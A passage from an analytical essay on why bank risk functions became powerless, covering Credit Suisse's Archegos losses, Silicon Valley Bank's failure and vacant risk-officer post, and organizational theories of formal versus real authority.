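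The supervisor had meanwhile escalated the breaches to senior risk officers, including the investment bank's CRO. But he assured them in the same message that he had no "acute counterparty concerns," which gave them little reason to hurry.

Analysts on both teams then noticed a more serious problem. Archegos had probably bought the same shares through its other banks, and if those banks demanded more margin, they could all sell at once. The business's analyst told the former salesman, who later said he had not focused on that part of the message. The credit risk analyst told his superiors on February 19. No one mentioned the risk when the oversight committee discussed Archegos again on March 8.

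### From $3 billion to $250 million

In February 2021 the bank finally calculated that dynamic margining, under the rules it already used for Archegos's purchased shares, would require the client to post another $3 billion on its swaps. The former salesman received that figure on February 10 and asked for easier rules, with an average margin of about 15 percent. He later explained that Archegos's other banks charged 15 to 20 percent and that he wanted a competitive offer. His team's proposal required about $1.3 billion. The special committee found no evidence that he had shown the credit risk team the $3 billion figure.

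The bank sent Archegos the proposal on February 24 and got no answer. By the meeting on March 8, Archegos's portfolio had reached $21 billion, about four times as large as the next-largest client's. The oversight committee decided to move Archegos to dynamic margining within a couple of weeks. If there was no progress by the middle of the following week, the bank would ask for another $250 million. The bank never collected this money, which was a twelfth of what the existing rules required, and no one at the meeting could later recall how they had chosen the figure.

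Archegos began withdrawing its gains instead. Between March 11 and March 19, the bank paid it $2.4 billion in seven installments. The two risk teams had arranged in February that no excess margin would leave without their approval, so they could have used these withdrawal requests to press for the new terms. They approved every payment, through the two analysts who covered Archegos. One of those analysts had written the e-mail about backbone in September.

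They reasoned that the contract entitled Archegos to the money and that Archegos was still leaving at least $500 million with the bank. The Prudential Regulation Authority agreed that the contract required the payments, but the contract also allowed the bank to demand more initial margin at three days' notice. According to FINMA, nothing indicates that the bank considered suspending the payments or offsetting them against new collateral.

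It is unclear how much the bank would have saved by acting more firmly, and the special committee declined to guess. If nothing else had changed, keeping the $2.4 billion would have reduced the loss to about $3.1 billion, and collecting the full $3 billion in February would have reduced it to about $2.5 billion. But either demand might have led Archegos to default sooner or take its business elsewhere. Either outcome could also have reduced the bank's loss, since the portfolio was still growing.

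During the week of March 22, shares in the media company ViacomCBS, Archegos's largest holding, fell sharply after it announced a share sale. Other holdings fell too. On March 24 the credit risk team confirmed that it had no immediate concerns about Archegos. That day the bank calculated that it would have to demand $2.7 billion the next morning, and Archegos said it could not pay. The group's CRO and the investment bank's chief executive learned of the problem that evening, and neither recalled having heard of Archegos before.

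### Lara Warner and the loss of experienced staff

Lara Warner was the group's CRO from 2019 until April 2021. The special committee found no evidence that anyone had warned her about Archegos. The investment bank's CRO, who reported to her, knew about the breaches but did not raise them with her. Under the bank's rules, he had to sign off on stress breaches above $125 million, and only those above $1 billion had to go to the group's chief credit officer. In 2020 the reported figures for Archegos stayed below $1 billion.

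The directors had even less chance of noticing, because Archegos appeared in their papers once, in December 2020, on page 47 of an appendix that listed many other clients. The two executives who jointly ran the hedge fund business received weekly reports on Archegos, but each thought overseeing its swaps was not his job.

Warner was, however, responsible for the condition of the risk function, which had lost many of its experienced managers. It had 94 managing directors in 2019, and 37 of them had left by the end of March 2021, mostly involuntarily. The bank filled about 80 percent of the vacancies at that rank by promoting its own staff. The special committee linked the departures to years of cost-cutting and did not single her out for blame.

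The business's own risk team also became more junior. Its analyst covering Archegos had previously handled 15 to 20 clients in another department and now had about 100. The credit risk team for American hedge funds was often behind on its reviews. It received verified stress figures only once a month and had to ask the business for details of a client's holdings.

This helps explain why breaches stayed open for months and requests went unanswered, but it explains less about the decisions at the top. The people who saw the danger most clearly were fairly junior. The oversight committee of senior executives had the main figures but set no deadline in September. More experienced staff might have pressed harder, but they would have needed to persuade the same executives.

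### The lesson of Malachite

Credit Suisse had encountered most of these weaknesses a year earlier. In March 2020 another hedge fund, Malachite Capital Management, defaulted and cost the bank $214 million. The bank had earned only $6.85 million in revenue from Malachite over six years. Like Archegos, Malachite had exceeded its limits and posted fixed initial margin, and the bank had not used its right to ask for more. The same credit risk analyst covered both clients.

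After the Malachite loss, the bank's directors demanded an investigation. The internal auditors found that the standard stress tests missed risks specific to one client, and they recommended closer attention to breaches. As a result, the bank created its oversight committee and looked for other clients with risky, concentrated positions. But it left swaps like Archegos's out of this search because they seemed simpler than Malachite's trades.

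In October 2020 the internal auditors gave the bank's oversight of trading clients' credit risk a C-minus. They counted 180 breaches caused by clients' own trading or collateral movements, which had been open for an average of 47 days, and another 824 caused by market movements, which had been open for an average of 100 days. The long delay over Archegos was therefore fairly typical of how the bank handled breaches. The Prudential Regulation Authority found that the bank had closed some of its post-Malachite remedial work too early and that other measures did not work well.

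The oversight committee was supposed to compare each client's risk with the revenue it brought in. The bank earned about $16 million from Archegos in 2020, and the business hoped for $40 million in 2021. The loss was more than 300 times the 2020 revenue.

### Who was to blame

The special committee held the business mainly responsible because it had taken the risk and refused to have difficult conversations with the client. But it also found that the risk function had "enabled" this behavior by adopting the business's excuses and failing to impose deadlines. The bank took action against 23 employees in the business and the risk function, dismissing nine and imposing penalties of about $70 million.

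Regulators assigned blame somewhat differently. In July 2023 the Federal Reserve Board (2023) fined UBS, which had by then bought Credit Suisse, $268.5 million. Its order emphasized "repeated escalation of red flags by staff to multiple levels of management," according to Investment Executive's *UBS sanctioned for Credit Suisse’s Archegos failures*. FINMA found that the responsible employees had acted in the client's favor and repeatedly raised limits as the risk of loss grew. It concluded that the bank had "seriously and systematically" violated Swiss banking law, and opened proceedings against an unnamed former manager.

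Britain's Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA) criticized both lines of defense. It found that the business's own risk team had failed to challenge the traders and that the independent risk function in London had not taken enough responsibility for trades that colleagues in New York arranged. The PRA had warned the bank about such trades in 2019 and 2020. It fined the bank £87 million, after a 30 percent discount for settling early, which was the largest fine it had ever imposed (*The PRA imposes record fine of £87m on Credit Suisse*, 2023). About $5.1 billion of the loss fell on the two British subsidiaries.

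Most of the important concessions needed the agreement of Credit Suisse's risk function, which gave it. Risk staff accepted the milder test, proposed the higher limits and approved the payments in March. Executives can fairly be said to have overruled the supervisor's request for $1 billion, and the American emphasis on ignored warnings might suggest that they simply overruled risk staff throughout. The special committee's account, in which the risk function had the facts and gave way, fits the record better.

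There is also no sign that the bank punished anyone for objecting, and it later commended some risk employees for escalating their concerns. The pressure came mainly from the fear of losing a client. After the default, the bank required that the chair of the board's risk committee be told whenever the business appealed a risk decision to a more senior risk manager. The Federal Reserve Board (2026) ended its order against UBS and the Credit Suisse companies on May 12, 2026.

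### The collapse of March 2023

Archegos did not directly bring down Credit Suisse. FINMA put the bank's position at $24 billion, more than half of the group's equity. The equity was therefore less than $48 billion, and the loss was at least 11 percent of it. This was severe, but the bank could absorb it. The subsidiary that held the swaps fell below its minimum for cash and easily sold assets (95.5 percent against a required 100), but it met the requirement again by mid-April 2021.

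Credit Suisse failed because its customers stopped trusting it. They withdrew large sums in October 2022 and again in March 2023, after Silicon Valley Bank collapsed. On March 19 the Swiss government announced that UBS would take over the bank. In a separate review of the crisis, published in December 2023, FINMA attributed the loss of confidence to repeated scandals, management failures and a poorly executed strategy. A year later, a Swiss parliamentary inquiry also blamed years of mismanagement. The Archegos loss was one of those scandals and contributed to the distrust, but the bank survived for two years after it.

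## Silicon Valley Bank and the vacant post of chief risk officer

Silicon Valley Bank, based in Santa Clara, California, served technology start-ups and their investors. It had no chief risk officer for about eight months of 2022, and it failed on March 10, 2023, after customers tried to withdraw most of its deposits in two days. The bank had bought most of the bonds that ruined it before the post fell vacant, and its risk staff had little influence even when they had a chief, so the vacancy alone does not explain the failure.

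### When the post was empty

The bank's parent company, SVB Financial Group (2023), told shareholders that in early 2022 it began talking to its CRO, Laura Izurieta, about leaving the role. She stopped serving as CRO on April 29, moved to a non-executive job with transition duties, and left the company on October 1. The search for a successor lasted until December, according to the Federal Reserve's *Supervision of SVBFG by Critical Risk Areas*, a chapter of its April 2023 review of the failure. In January 2023, the company announced that it had hired Kim Olson (Legal Dive), who had been CRO at Sumitomo Mitsui Banking Corporation (SVB). The San Francisco Standard's *Fed Faults Itself, Silicon Valley Bank Executives for Collapse* (2023) overstates the gap as roughly a year.

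While the post was vacant, a committee of senior risk officers ran the risk function. Many of them were new, and in August 2022 supervisors noted that they were "still completing baseline assessments."

Greg Becker, the chief executive, had told supervisors in February that he intended to replace Izurieta. By then both the supervisors and the bank had concluded that she lacked the experience for a bank of its size. She and the other managers had not noticed that a year-long program to meet the stricter rules for large banks was failing. The Federal Reserve inspector general's *Material Loss Review of Silicon Valley Bank* (2023) also attributes her removal to concerns about her experience and qualifications. Neither review connects it to a warning she had given, so her case differs from those of Moore, Cathcart and Roseman. The company described the separation as "without cause" and paid her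 about $2.4 million, including $1.5 million for five months of transition services.

### Bonds that lost value and deposits that could leave

A bond normally pays a fixed rate of interest, so its price falls when interest rates rise. No one will pay full price for a bond that yields 1.5 percent when a new one yields 4 percent. Duration measures how sensitive the price is to interest rates. According to the Federal Reserve's *Evolution of Silicon Valley Bank*, the bonds the bank had said it would hold until they matured had an average duration of 6.2 years at the end of 2022. A portfolio with that duration loses roughly 6.2 percent of its value for each percentage point that rates rise.

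Suppose a bank has $100 million of deposits and $10 million of capital. It keeps $10 million in cash, lends $40 million at rates that move with the market, and buys $60 million of bonds with a duration of 6.2 years.

| Rise in interest rates | Market value of the bonds | Capital if the bank counts the loss |
|---|---|---|
| None | $60 million | $10 million |
| 1 percentage point | $56.3 million | $6.3 million |
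| 2.5 percentage points | $50.7 million | $0.7 million |

The bank can leave the loss out of its balance sheet as long as it intends and is able to hold the bonds to maturity. If the depositors stay, the bonds eventually pay in full, though in the meantime the bank may have to pay more for deposits than the bonds earn.

But suppose rates have risen by 2.5 points and depositors ask for $30 million in one day. The bank pays out its $10 million in cash. To raise the other $20 million, it has to sell bonds it bought for $23.7 million. Once it sells some of the bonds it had promised to hold, it generally has to revalue the rest at market prices, and the whole $9.3 million loss appears on its balance sheet. The remaining depositors can then see that the bank has almost no capital left.

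Deposit insurance is supposed to keep depositors calm, but it ordinarily covers only $250,000 per customer. A start-up with $10 million in its account has $9.75 million at risk if the bank fails, and gains nothing by waiting to withdraw it. At the end of 2022, about 94 percent of Silicon Valley Bank's deposits were uninsured, compared with an average of 41 percent at other large banks.

The bank roughly tripled in size between 2019 and 2021 as venture capital flowed into its customers' accounts. It put much of the money into bonds, and its securities grew from $23 billion in 2018 to $125 billion in 2021. The Federal Reserve then raised its main interest rate from 0.25 percent in March 2022 to 4.5 percent in December. According to the Federal Reserve OIG, the unrecorded loss on the bonds the bank meant to hold to maturity grew that year from $1.3 billion to $15.2 billion, nearly as much as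 the bank's equity of $15.5 billion. The bank's regulatory capital ratio, which excluded this loss, was still better than the average for large banks.

On March 8, 2023, the company announced that it had sold $21 billion of its other securities at a loss of $1.8 billion and planned to raise capital. The next day, customers withdrew about $42 billion, a quarter of all deposits, and asked to withdraw another $100 billion the following morning. California's regulator closed the bank before it had to pay those requests.

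### New assumptions, same bonds

The bank measured its interest-rate risk in two ways. One estimated how a change in rates would affect net interest income over the next year or so. Net interest income is what the bank earned on loans and bonds minus what it paid for funding. The other, economic value of equity (EVE), estimated how the change would affect the present value of everything the bank owned minus everything it owed. EVE is better at showing the risk of funding long-dated bonds with deposits that may be withdrawn.

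The bank had exceeded its limits on economic value of equity (EVE) on and off since 2017, according to the Federal Reserve's *Executive Summary*. An internal chart showed breaches for most of the period from September 2020 to October 2022. But the risk appetite statement that the directors approved omitted EVE and limited only the effect on income if interest rates gradually fell by one percentage point. The board's risk committee received reports of the EVE breaches, but the Federal Reserve found no evidence that the full board knew of them.

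EVE depends heavily on how long the bank assumes its depositors will stay, because cheap deposits become more valuable to a bank when market rates rise. In the example above, a one-point rise in rates lowers the value of the bonds by $3.7 million. If the bank assumes its deposits have a duration of two years, their value to the bank rises by about $2 million, so EVE falls by $1.7 million, or 17 percent of capital, which would breach a limit of 10 percent. If the bank assumes three years instead, the deposits gain about $3 million in value and EVE falls by only 7 percent of capital, which is within the limit. The new assumption removes the breach without changing which bonds the bank owns or how soon its customers can leave.

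Silicon Valley Bank made this kind of change in April 2022. It had a consultant's study and some of its own analysis to support the assumption that deposits would last longer. The Federal Reserve still considered the assumption poorly supported, because many of the deposits were recent, the bank had little historical data, and rapidly rising rates tend to make customers move their money. Customers did move their money, and the bank soon exceeded its EVE limits again.

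The Washington Post (2023) reported that the bank began a strategy of buying longer-term investments in 2020, and that executives later changed the assumptions of an interest-rate model despite some employees' concerns. Its account of the risk the model had shown relies on two unnamed former employees, so it is weaker evidence than the bank's own records.

In March 2022, the bank also began removing the hedges that protected its income against rising rates, and it removed the rest in July. Its managers could take a profit on the hedges and wanted to guard against a fall in rates, which they thought a recession might bring, but rates kept rising.

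The bank's managers adjusted a second model in autumn 2022. From July the bank had to hold enough liquid assets to survive 30 days of stress, and its own test showed a shortfall of about $18 billion at the end of August. In October the managers revised their assumptions about undrawn loans and payments during the day, which reduced the requirement by about $13 billion. The Federal Reserve could not establish why they did this. Besides changing the model, they were borrowing more and trying to arrange new sources of cash, but they had not finished those arrangements when the run began.

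Both changes at Silicon Valley Bank, like Credit Suisse's switch to a milder stress test, came soon after a breach and did nothing to reduce the risk. Banks do have to revise their models, and a revision that lowers the estimated risk can be correct. An independent review could have determined whether each change corrected the model or merely excused the breach. The bank had a financial risk group that might have done this, but the Federal Reserve found that the group collaborated with the business more than it challenged it.

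The company had disclosed EVE to investors for about a decade, but it then omitted the measure from its last annual report, published two weeks before the failure, without explaining why, according to Bloomberg Law.

### What supervisors had already found

On paper, the risk function had close ties to the board. The board had a separate risk committee of independent directors. In March 2023 the company told shareholders that directors regularly met risk staff in closed sessions and that the risk committee helped evaluate the CRO's performance.

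Ten months earlier, however, on May 31, 2022, the Federal Reserve Bank of San Francisco and the California Department of Financial Protection and Innovation (2022) had written to the directors that the risk committee held no executive sessions with the CRO and relied heavily on the chief executive to assess her work. They concluded that the risk function "either lacks or has not effectively used its authority and stature." Management committees that discussed risk could only advise, and the bank's rules did not specify who had to approve a plan for ending a breach. Executives' pay took little account of risk. The supervisors ordered the board to arrange private sessions with the CRO, so the company's later description may reflect a real improvement.

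Examiners had criticized Silicon Valley Bank's risk management for years. In April 2020 they called the risk function immature and short of authority, tools and resources, but rated the bank's management satisfactory. They gave the same rating in May 2021, because profits were good and the weaknesses had not yet caused losses. A larger and more experienced team took over that year and saw the problems by the autumn, but was reluctant to reverse such a recent rating without more evidence. It lowered the rating in August 2022, then spent more than seven months preparing an agreement that would have committed the bank to fixing the problems. The bank failed before receiving it, with 31 supervisory findings still open, about three times as many as its peers.

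Federal rules required a company of this size to have a CRO with suitable experience, so supervisors could have cited the company for a violation when the post was vacant. They decided not to because the company was looking for a CRO.

The examiners also spent much of their time on the wrong subject. They postponed an examination of interest-rate risk until the third quarter of 2023 so that they could look at governance and liquidity first. A witness told the House Oversight Committee (2023) that supervision had come to resemble management consulting and that examiners should concentrate on the core financial risks. The inspector general similarly found that they should have looked much harder at how rising rates were affecting the bank's bonds. The examiners' governance findings were accurate, though limited.

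There is less agreement on why supervisors were so slow. The Federal Reserve's review attributes this partly to a less assertive policy that staff said they had felt since about 2018, but the law firm Davis Polk pointed out that the inspector general does not. According to the Federal Reserve, reviews after the 2008 crisis had already found that supervisors identified deficiencies but did not always demand quick correction.

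### Cause or symptom

If the empty post caused the failure, the decisive mistakes should date from the months when it was empty. Most of them are older.

| Subject | Before the post fell vacant | While it was vacant |
|---|---|---|
| Bonds | Securities grew to $125 billion by the end of 2021 | Losses on them mounted |
| Hedges | The bank began removing them in March 2022 | It removed the rest in July 2022 |
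| Models | It assumed longer-lasting deposits in April 2022 | It eased its liquidity test in October 2022 |
| Directors | The risk committee received reports of EVE breaches | Managers first properly highlighted the cash problem to the full board in November 2022 |

A capable CRO appointed in May 2022 might still have helped by opposing the removal of the remaining hedges and taking the liquidity shortfall to the directors in the summer. The Federal Reserve accepted that the vacancy removed a layer of oversight. But the bonds were already losing value, and a new CRO would have had to persuade executives to sell them at a loss even though their bonuses depended on profits. The vacancy probably deprived the bank of a chance to limit the damage, but it cannot explain how the bank came to be so exposed.

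The dates better fit the other reading, that the vacancy was a symptom of a board and management that did not value the risk function. The bank could have kept Izurieta in the job until it found a successor, or named one person to act as CRO, and its failure to do either suggests that it did not think the matter urgent. But Becker removed her for a reason that supervisors shared, and the bank hired several risk officers from larger banks while it searched. The missing private sessions, the years of breaches and the directors' decision to leave EVE out of the risk appetite are stronger signs of neglect, and all date from when the bank had a CRO.

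An empty risk post at a bank or an AI developer is still worth noticing, mainly as a reason to ask who is doing the work and whether that person can stop anything. A long vacancy, such as the two years Lehman left its top market risk job empty, is harder to excuse as a careful search. Outsiders may also learn of a vacancy too late to act on it. Silicon Valley Bank's parent gave the date of Izurieta's departure in a filing from March 3, 2023, a week before the bank failed.

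### The claims against executives and directors

The Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC), which took over the failed bank, sued some of the bank's former leaders on January 16, 2025 (The D&O Diary, *FDIC Files Liability Action Against Former SVB Executives*, 2025). The defendants are six former officers, including Becker and the finance chief, Daniel Beck, and 11 former directors. The FDIC alleges that they ignored the bank's own risk policies in pursuit of short-term profit, according to Banking Dive. It objects to the unhedged bonds and to the bank's $294 million dividend to its parent in December 2022, which it calls "grossly imprudent." A spokesperson for Becker's lawyer told Claims Journal (2025) that the lawyer was traveling and could not comment.

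SVB's former officers have less legal protection than Valukas expected Delaware law to give Lehman's officers. In February 2026 a federal judge ruled that the business judgment rule did not protect them and that the FDIC needed to prove only ordinary negligence, according to Bloomberg Government's *Ex-SVB Officers Lose FDIC Fight to Use Stronger Liability Shield* (2026). California does extend the rule to directors, so the board that approved the risk appetite will be harder to hold liable than the executives who worked within it.

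## What made the risk functions powerless

Silicon Valley Bank had no CRO for about eight months. Credit Suisse had a large risk department that could refuse credit, but it also failed to stop the exposure that hurt the bank. Risk functions evidently become powerless in different ways, and comparing the six firms helps to distinguish them.

| Firm | Who set the limits | Did risk staff have the facts? | Did they object? | How far the objection went | What management did | What happened to the officer |
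|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lehman Brothers | The Executive Committee | Mostly, but daily figures omitted Archstone for 11 weeks | Yes, to some increases | The chief executive | Dropped one limit and repeatedly raised another | Lehman replaced Antoncic; no proven link to her dissent |
| HBOS | Management; Group Risk had no veto | On Retail's selling, yes; on total property lending, no | Moore did, mainly about Retail | The board and its audit committee | Gave the top risk post to a sales executive | HBOS dismissed Moore; the reason is disputed |
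| Washington Mutual | The CRO set some, but the businesses applied them | Yes | Vanasek and Cathcart both did | A director and the regulator | Kept Cathcart out of meetings and off the board's agenda | The bank dismissed Cathcart; Vanasek had retired |
| MF Global | The board, which delegated some increases | On the bonds, yes; on available cash, only partly | Roseman warned about cash; Stockman objected later | The full board | Raised the limit, then stopped buying but refused to hedge | MF Global replaced Roseman; the reason is disputed |
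| Credit Suisse | The independent credit risk team | On the breaches, yes; on the $3 billion margin figure, apparently not | Yes, but they gave way | The investment bank's CRO | Offered partial remedies, which risk staff accepted | No sign of punishment for objecting |
| Silicon Valley Bank | The board set the risk appetite, which left out EVE | They knew of the EVE breaches | No documented objection by the CRO | Reports of breaches reached the board's risk committee | Changed the models and removed hedges | The bank removed Izurieta for inexperience and left the post empty |

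All six firms failed, needed rescue or took a huge loss. Sound banks also raise limits and replace risk officers, so the table can show how a risk function loses influence but not how often that leads to disaster.

### The mechanisms

Managers can make a risk officer powerless by keeping the officer out of decisions. Washington Mutual is the clearest case, and Lehman's risk managers had little say over Archstone. Exclusion explains much less at MF Global, where Roseman presented his scenarios to the directors in person, or at Credit Suisse, where a CRO co-chaired the committee that discussed Archegos.

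Risk functions also lost power when others could move their limits. According to an internal presentation from Lehman Brothers, the Executive Committee approved the firm's risk appetite every year, so the people who wanted growth also decided how much risk the firm could take. Independent limits are not enough either, since at Credit Suisse the risk staff themselves proposed the higher limit for Archegos. Silicon Valley Bank got the same relief from its limits by changing a model's assumptions. MF Global's board raised its limits openly and before the positions exceeded them, which looks more like an ordinary business decision.

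Dismissal is harder to assess. Lehman, HBOS, Washington Mutual and MF Global all replaced an officer who had objected, but no document proves that the objection was the reason. The effect on colleagues is better documented. Two Lehman executives held back because they thought Gelband had lost his job partly for opposing the same loans. Fear of dismissal explains little at Credit Suisse, which seems to have punished no one for speaking up, or at Silicon Valley Bank, where supervisors shared the chief executive's doubts about Izurieta.

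Risk staff may also depend on the business for information or goodwill. Credit Suisse's credit risk team depended on it for both. The team had to ask the business what Archegos held, and it came to share the business's fear of losing the client. HBOS could not total its property lending. At MF Global, Stockman relied on the finance and treasury staff, rather than the traders, to tell him how much cash the firm had. Lehman fits this pattern least well because its risk staff calculated exposures daily and were responsible for omitting Archstone.

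HBOS and Credit Suisse lost many of their experienced risk staff, which made it harder to challenge the business, but Cathcart and Roseman were experienced and still did not prevail. A vacant CRO post explains the least, because only Silicon Valley Bank lacked a CRO, and it had made most of its damaging decisions before the post fell empty.

### When the right to decide is worth little

*Formal and Real Authority in Organizations* (Aghion and Tirole, 1997) distinguishes formal authority, the right to decide, from real authority, effective control over the decision. Who has real authority depends on who has the information.

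In their model, a principal has formal authority over an agent who proposes projects. Each can investigate what the projects are worth. The principal succeeds with probability *E* and the agent with probability *e*, and each further increase in either probability takes more effort. The principal's favorite project is worth *B* to her. If the agent's favorite goes ahead instead, she gets *αB* on average, where *α* is a number between 0 and 1 that measures how well his preferences serve her interests. The agent gets *b* from his own favorite and *βb* from hers.

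If the principal is informed, she chooses her own favorite. If only the agent is informed, she accepts his proposal, because it is worth something to her on average and a blind choice of her own might be worse. If neither is informed, nothing goes ahead. Before subtracting the cost of her investigation, she can expect

*EB* + (1 − *E*)*eαB*.

The agent has real authority with probability (1 − *E*)*e*, although the formal right to decide is entirely hers.

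Suppose a credit officer can veto any deal or insist on different terms. The right deal would be worth $10 million to the bank, while the deal the business prefers is worth $4 million on average, so *α* is 0.4. The business knows its deals well, so it has a 90 percent chance of being informed. The officer, who covers many clients and gets her data late, has a 20 percent chance.

| Who is informed | Probability | What goes ahead | Average value to the bank |
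|---|---|---|---|
| The officer, whether or not the business is | 20% | The officer's choice | $10 million |
| Only the business | 72% | The business's choice | $4 million |
| Neither | 8% | Nothing | $0 |

The bank can expect $2 million from the first row and $2.88 million from the second, or $4.88 million in all. The officer makes the final decision on every deal, but the business gets the outcome it wants 72 percent of the time.

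Without the veto, the business would choose whenever it was informed, and the officer's suggestion would count only when the business was uninformed. The bank's expected value would then be $3.8 million instead of $4.88 million, so the veto is worth $1.08 million. It matters only when both sides know the facts, which happens 18 percent of the time. If the officer kept her veto and raised her chance of being informed to 80 percent, the expected value would rise to $8.72 million. With these numbers, better information adds more than three times as much value as the veto.

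The second gain would be somewhat smaller in practice, because a business that expects the officer to overrule it has less reason to look for good deals. If the business's chance of being informed fell to 30 percent, the bank would expect $8.24 million. Aghion and Tirole call the agent's willingness to search "initiative," and much of their paper is about how a superior can avoid stifling it.

Trust also affects how hard the officer looks. In this example, each percentage point she adds to her chance of being informed is worth $64,000. If she believed the business's favorite deals were nearly as good as her own, with *α* at 0.9, each point would be worth only $19,000. An officer who trusts the business will rationally check less, and if her trust is misplaced, she will check too little. At Credit Suisse, the credit risk team asked whether the business's own risk team was comfortable with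 Archegos's margin, and initially accepted its assurance.

The officer's authority can reduce what the business tells her. The business gets *βb* from her choice if she becomes informed, and *b* with probability *e* if she stays ignorant, so it gains from informing her only if *β* is greater than *e*. Here *e* is 0.9, so her choice would have to give the business more than 90 percent of what it gets from its own. If she could not overrule the business, it would lose nothing by sharing what it knows. This is consistent with the former salesman at Credit Suisse apparently never showing the $3 billion margin estimate to the credit risk team, though it does not prove that he withheld the figure for that reason.

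Overload and urgency both lower *E*. A superior with many subordinates has less attention for each, and one with a short deadline makes only a cursory check. Aghion and Tirole observe that outside directors who wait for the annual report before getting involved usually have to approve it. Authority that is hard to use has a similar effect. If the business can start a deal without permission and stopping it later is expensive, the superior will step in only when the stakes are high. Credit Suisse's unused right to demand more margin from Archegos is an example.

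The model fits Washington Mutual well. The board had every formal power over the chief executive, but his managers controlled what the board saw. The model has little to explain at Lehman, where the executives had both the right to decide and enough information to do so, and they overruled Antoncic, who was an adviser.

The model has more trouble explaining why an officer with authority and information would still do nothing. Credit Suisse's risk staff did not know everything about Archegos, but they knew that one measure of exposure had reached ten times its limit. In the model, an informed principal imposes her choice without worrying about an awkward conversation or a colleague's bonus, and no one can remove her for using her authority.

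A risk officer who knows too little to judge a deal shouldn't always approve it, either. In the basic model, the agent's favorite project is never bad enough for an uninformed principal to refuse it, but in banking it can be. If nine in ten of the deals a business wants are worth $6 million each and the tenth loses $100 million, the average deal loses $4.6 million, and an officer who cannot tell them apart should refuse them all. Aghion and Tirole acknowledge in a footnote that when some projects are harmful and the agent can prove which ones, the principal can withhold approval until the agent has ruled those out. Credit Suisse's risk staff could have made the business prove that the Archegos portfolio was safe, but they let the credit continue while they tried to find out.

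### Structures that inspire confidence

Organizations often ignore their own elaborate formal structures. Meyer and Rowan (1977), in *Institutionalized Organizations*, argued that organizations adopt many of these structures to look legitimate. Laws, professions and public opinion create shared ideas of what a proper hospital, school or company must have. An organization that conforms gains respect, resources and a better chance of survival, whether or not the structure improves its work.

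Following a general rule causes trouble when the rule does not suit a particular case or costs money to follow. The organization could defy the rule, shut out the people who care about it, admit that its structure is for show, or promise to reform. Meyer and Rowan think these are only partial solutions. A more stable one is "decoupling," or keeping the structure while letting the daily work go on separately. Managers leave goals vague, inspect as little as possible, and count activities instead of results. A hospital, for instance, records the patients it treats and tries to ignore how many it cures.

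Decoupling depends on good faith and does not require anyone to lie. Employees assume their colleagues are doing their jobs, avoid embarrassing questions and overlook anomalies. Outside bodies often do the same, accepting credentials and categories at face value. Meyer and Rowan call the resulting confidence "in no way fraudulent" and suggest it may help people do their best.

Their main examples are schools and hospitals, whose results are hard to judge. But they note that even companies under strong market pressure have units whose contribution to production is obscure, so the argument can apply to a bank even though it can measure a trader's profit every day. A risk function is a good example of such a unit because much of its value lies in losses that never happen. It is easier to show that the function exists, meets regularly and follows its procedures than to show that it prevented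 a loss.

This helps explain Lehman's backdated limit increase, Group Risk's after-the-fact checks on corporate loans at HBOS, Ellis's rebuke to Moore for circulating his report, and the FSA's expression of confidence in Group Risk the day after Moore complained. In each case, people maintained the formal structure or protected its reputation but left the underlying risk unchanged.

MF Global is a counterexample because its directors made the real decision through the formal procedure. Its limits governed the size of the bond positions, and the directors debated Roseman's scenarios before rejecting his concern, though they may have judged badly. Lehman's limits also had some practical use, because its risk staff measured exposure against them every day and executives eventually tried to reduce that exposure.

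The theory also explains little about dissent. It describes people who protect one another's confidence, which suggests that colleagues would resent someone like Moore or Cathcart for disturbing it, but it gives no particular reason why either would do so. Its prediction about survival is even less accurate here, because a bank's lenders and depositors can leave within days, while a school can keep its funding for years after its teaching declines. Proper committees and charters may have helped these firms win trust, but they did not protect the firms once that trust was gone.

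The two theories predict different results from reform. Better data and more time should make a risk officer more effective if information is the problem, but if legitimacy is the problem, a new rule may only produce another structure that has little to do with the work. Silicon Valley Bank's board risk committee, for example, did not prevent years of limit breaches. New structures may also have unintended effects. *The Hazards of Expert Control* (Dobbin, 2017) suggests that CROs encouraged the growth of risky derivatives after many banks created the post.

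### How risk managers gain influence

Fieldwork inside banks is more useful than either theory for explaining why officers with the same formal powers have different amounts of influence. In *How experts gain influence*, Mikes, Hall and Millo (2013) studied the risk groups of two British banks, which they call Saxon and Anglo. Although the two groups had equal influence in theory, Saxon's did important work throughout the bank, while few people noticed Anglo's outside its own specialties.

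The researchers attributed the difference to four skills. Saxon's risk managers looked for new issues where they could apply their expertise, and they built tools to spread it, such as a quarterly risk report. They used business managers' ideas in those tools but kept control of the design, and they made sure people outside the risk group could understand the results. Anglo's managers were good at only some of these skills. *How do risk managers become influential?* (2014), based on five years of research at two banks in Britain, also emphasizes tools, alongside personal connections with decision-makers.

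The Lehman case partly supports this, because Nagioff's stress test persuaded Fuld when arguments about limits had not. But Nagioff ran the business that held the loans. At MF Global, Roseman also had clear scenarios and a chance to explain them, and the board still raised the limit. A good tool can help a risk officer get a hearing, but the people listening may still have strong reasons to disagree.

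For *Risk Culture in Financial Organisations*, Power, Ashby and Palermo spent 18 months studying British banks and insurers. Most of the risk staff they met wanted to be the business's partners and not seem like its police. Some tried to win trust gradually by joining committees and getting to know managers, while others set up programs to train the business to think about risk. At one bank, an interviewee said the CRO had no "divine" right to sit on the main decision-making committees and had to earn a place by adding value. A risk manager elsewhere had canceled a monthly two-hour meeting with senior executives for lack of anything urgent to discuss, because he would lose their trust if he wasted their time. He may well have been right, but an officer who worries about seeming tedious could also decide not to mention a small breach that has lasted for months.

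Closeness to the business also creates a danger that Power and colleagues describe as "going native." The Credit Suisse analyst who came round to the business's view of Archegos may be an example. The record contains no evidence that anyone had threatened him. He depended on the people he was checking, and the bank's senior committee had just accepted their plan.

Organizations can get some of the benefits of closeness with less of the danger. One bank in the study created an oversight unit that reported to the board and could investigate any part of the business, while a separate team handled daily risk management. The researchers also visited an airline where several members of the safety department had been pilots, and some still flew. These staff understood the work and could take part in business decisions. HBOS's sales executives also knew the business when they took over Group Risk,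 but they had no experience of risk management.

These studies rely heavily on what risk staff said about their own work. Power and colleagues spoke mainly to people in risk functions, who may overestimate how much the business welcomes their advice. They also found that none of the organizations tried to measure how often risk staff and business managers dealt with each other. Aghion and Tirole suggest counting how often superiors overrule a subordinate, but warn that subordinates stop making proposals they expect to be overruled. A count of objections would look the same whether a quiet risk officer was satisfied, captured or resigned to defeat.

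### The case for letting executives overrule risk staff

There is a serious argument against making risk functions more powerful, although much of this discussion assumes that doing so would be better. Executives and directors answer for the whole firm, including the profits it needs to survive, while risk staff see mainly what could go wrong. A risk function that could veto everything would be running the company without being responsible for its results.

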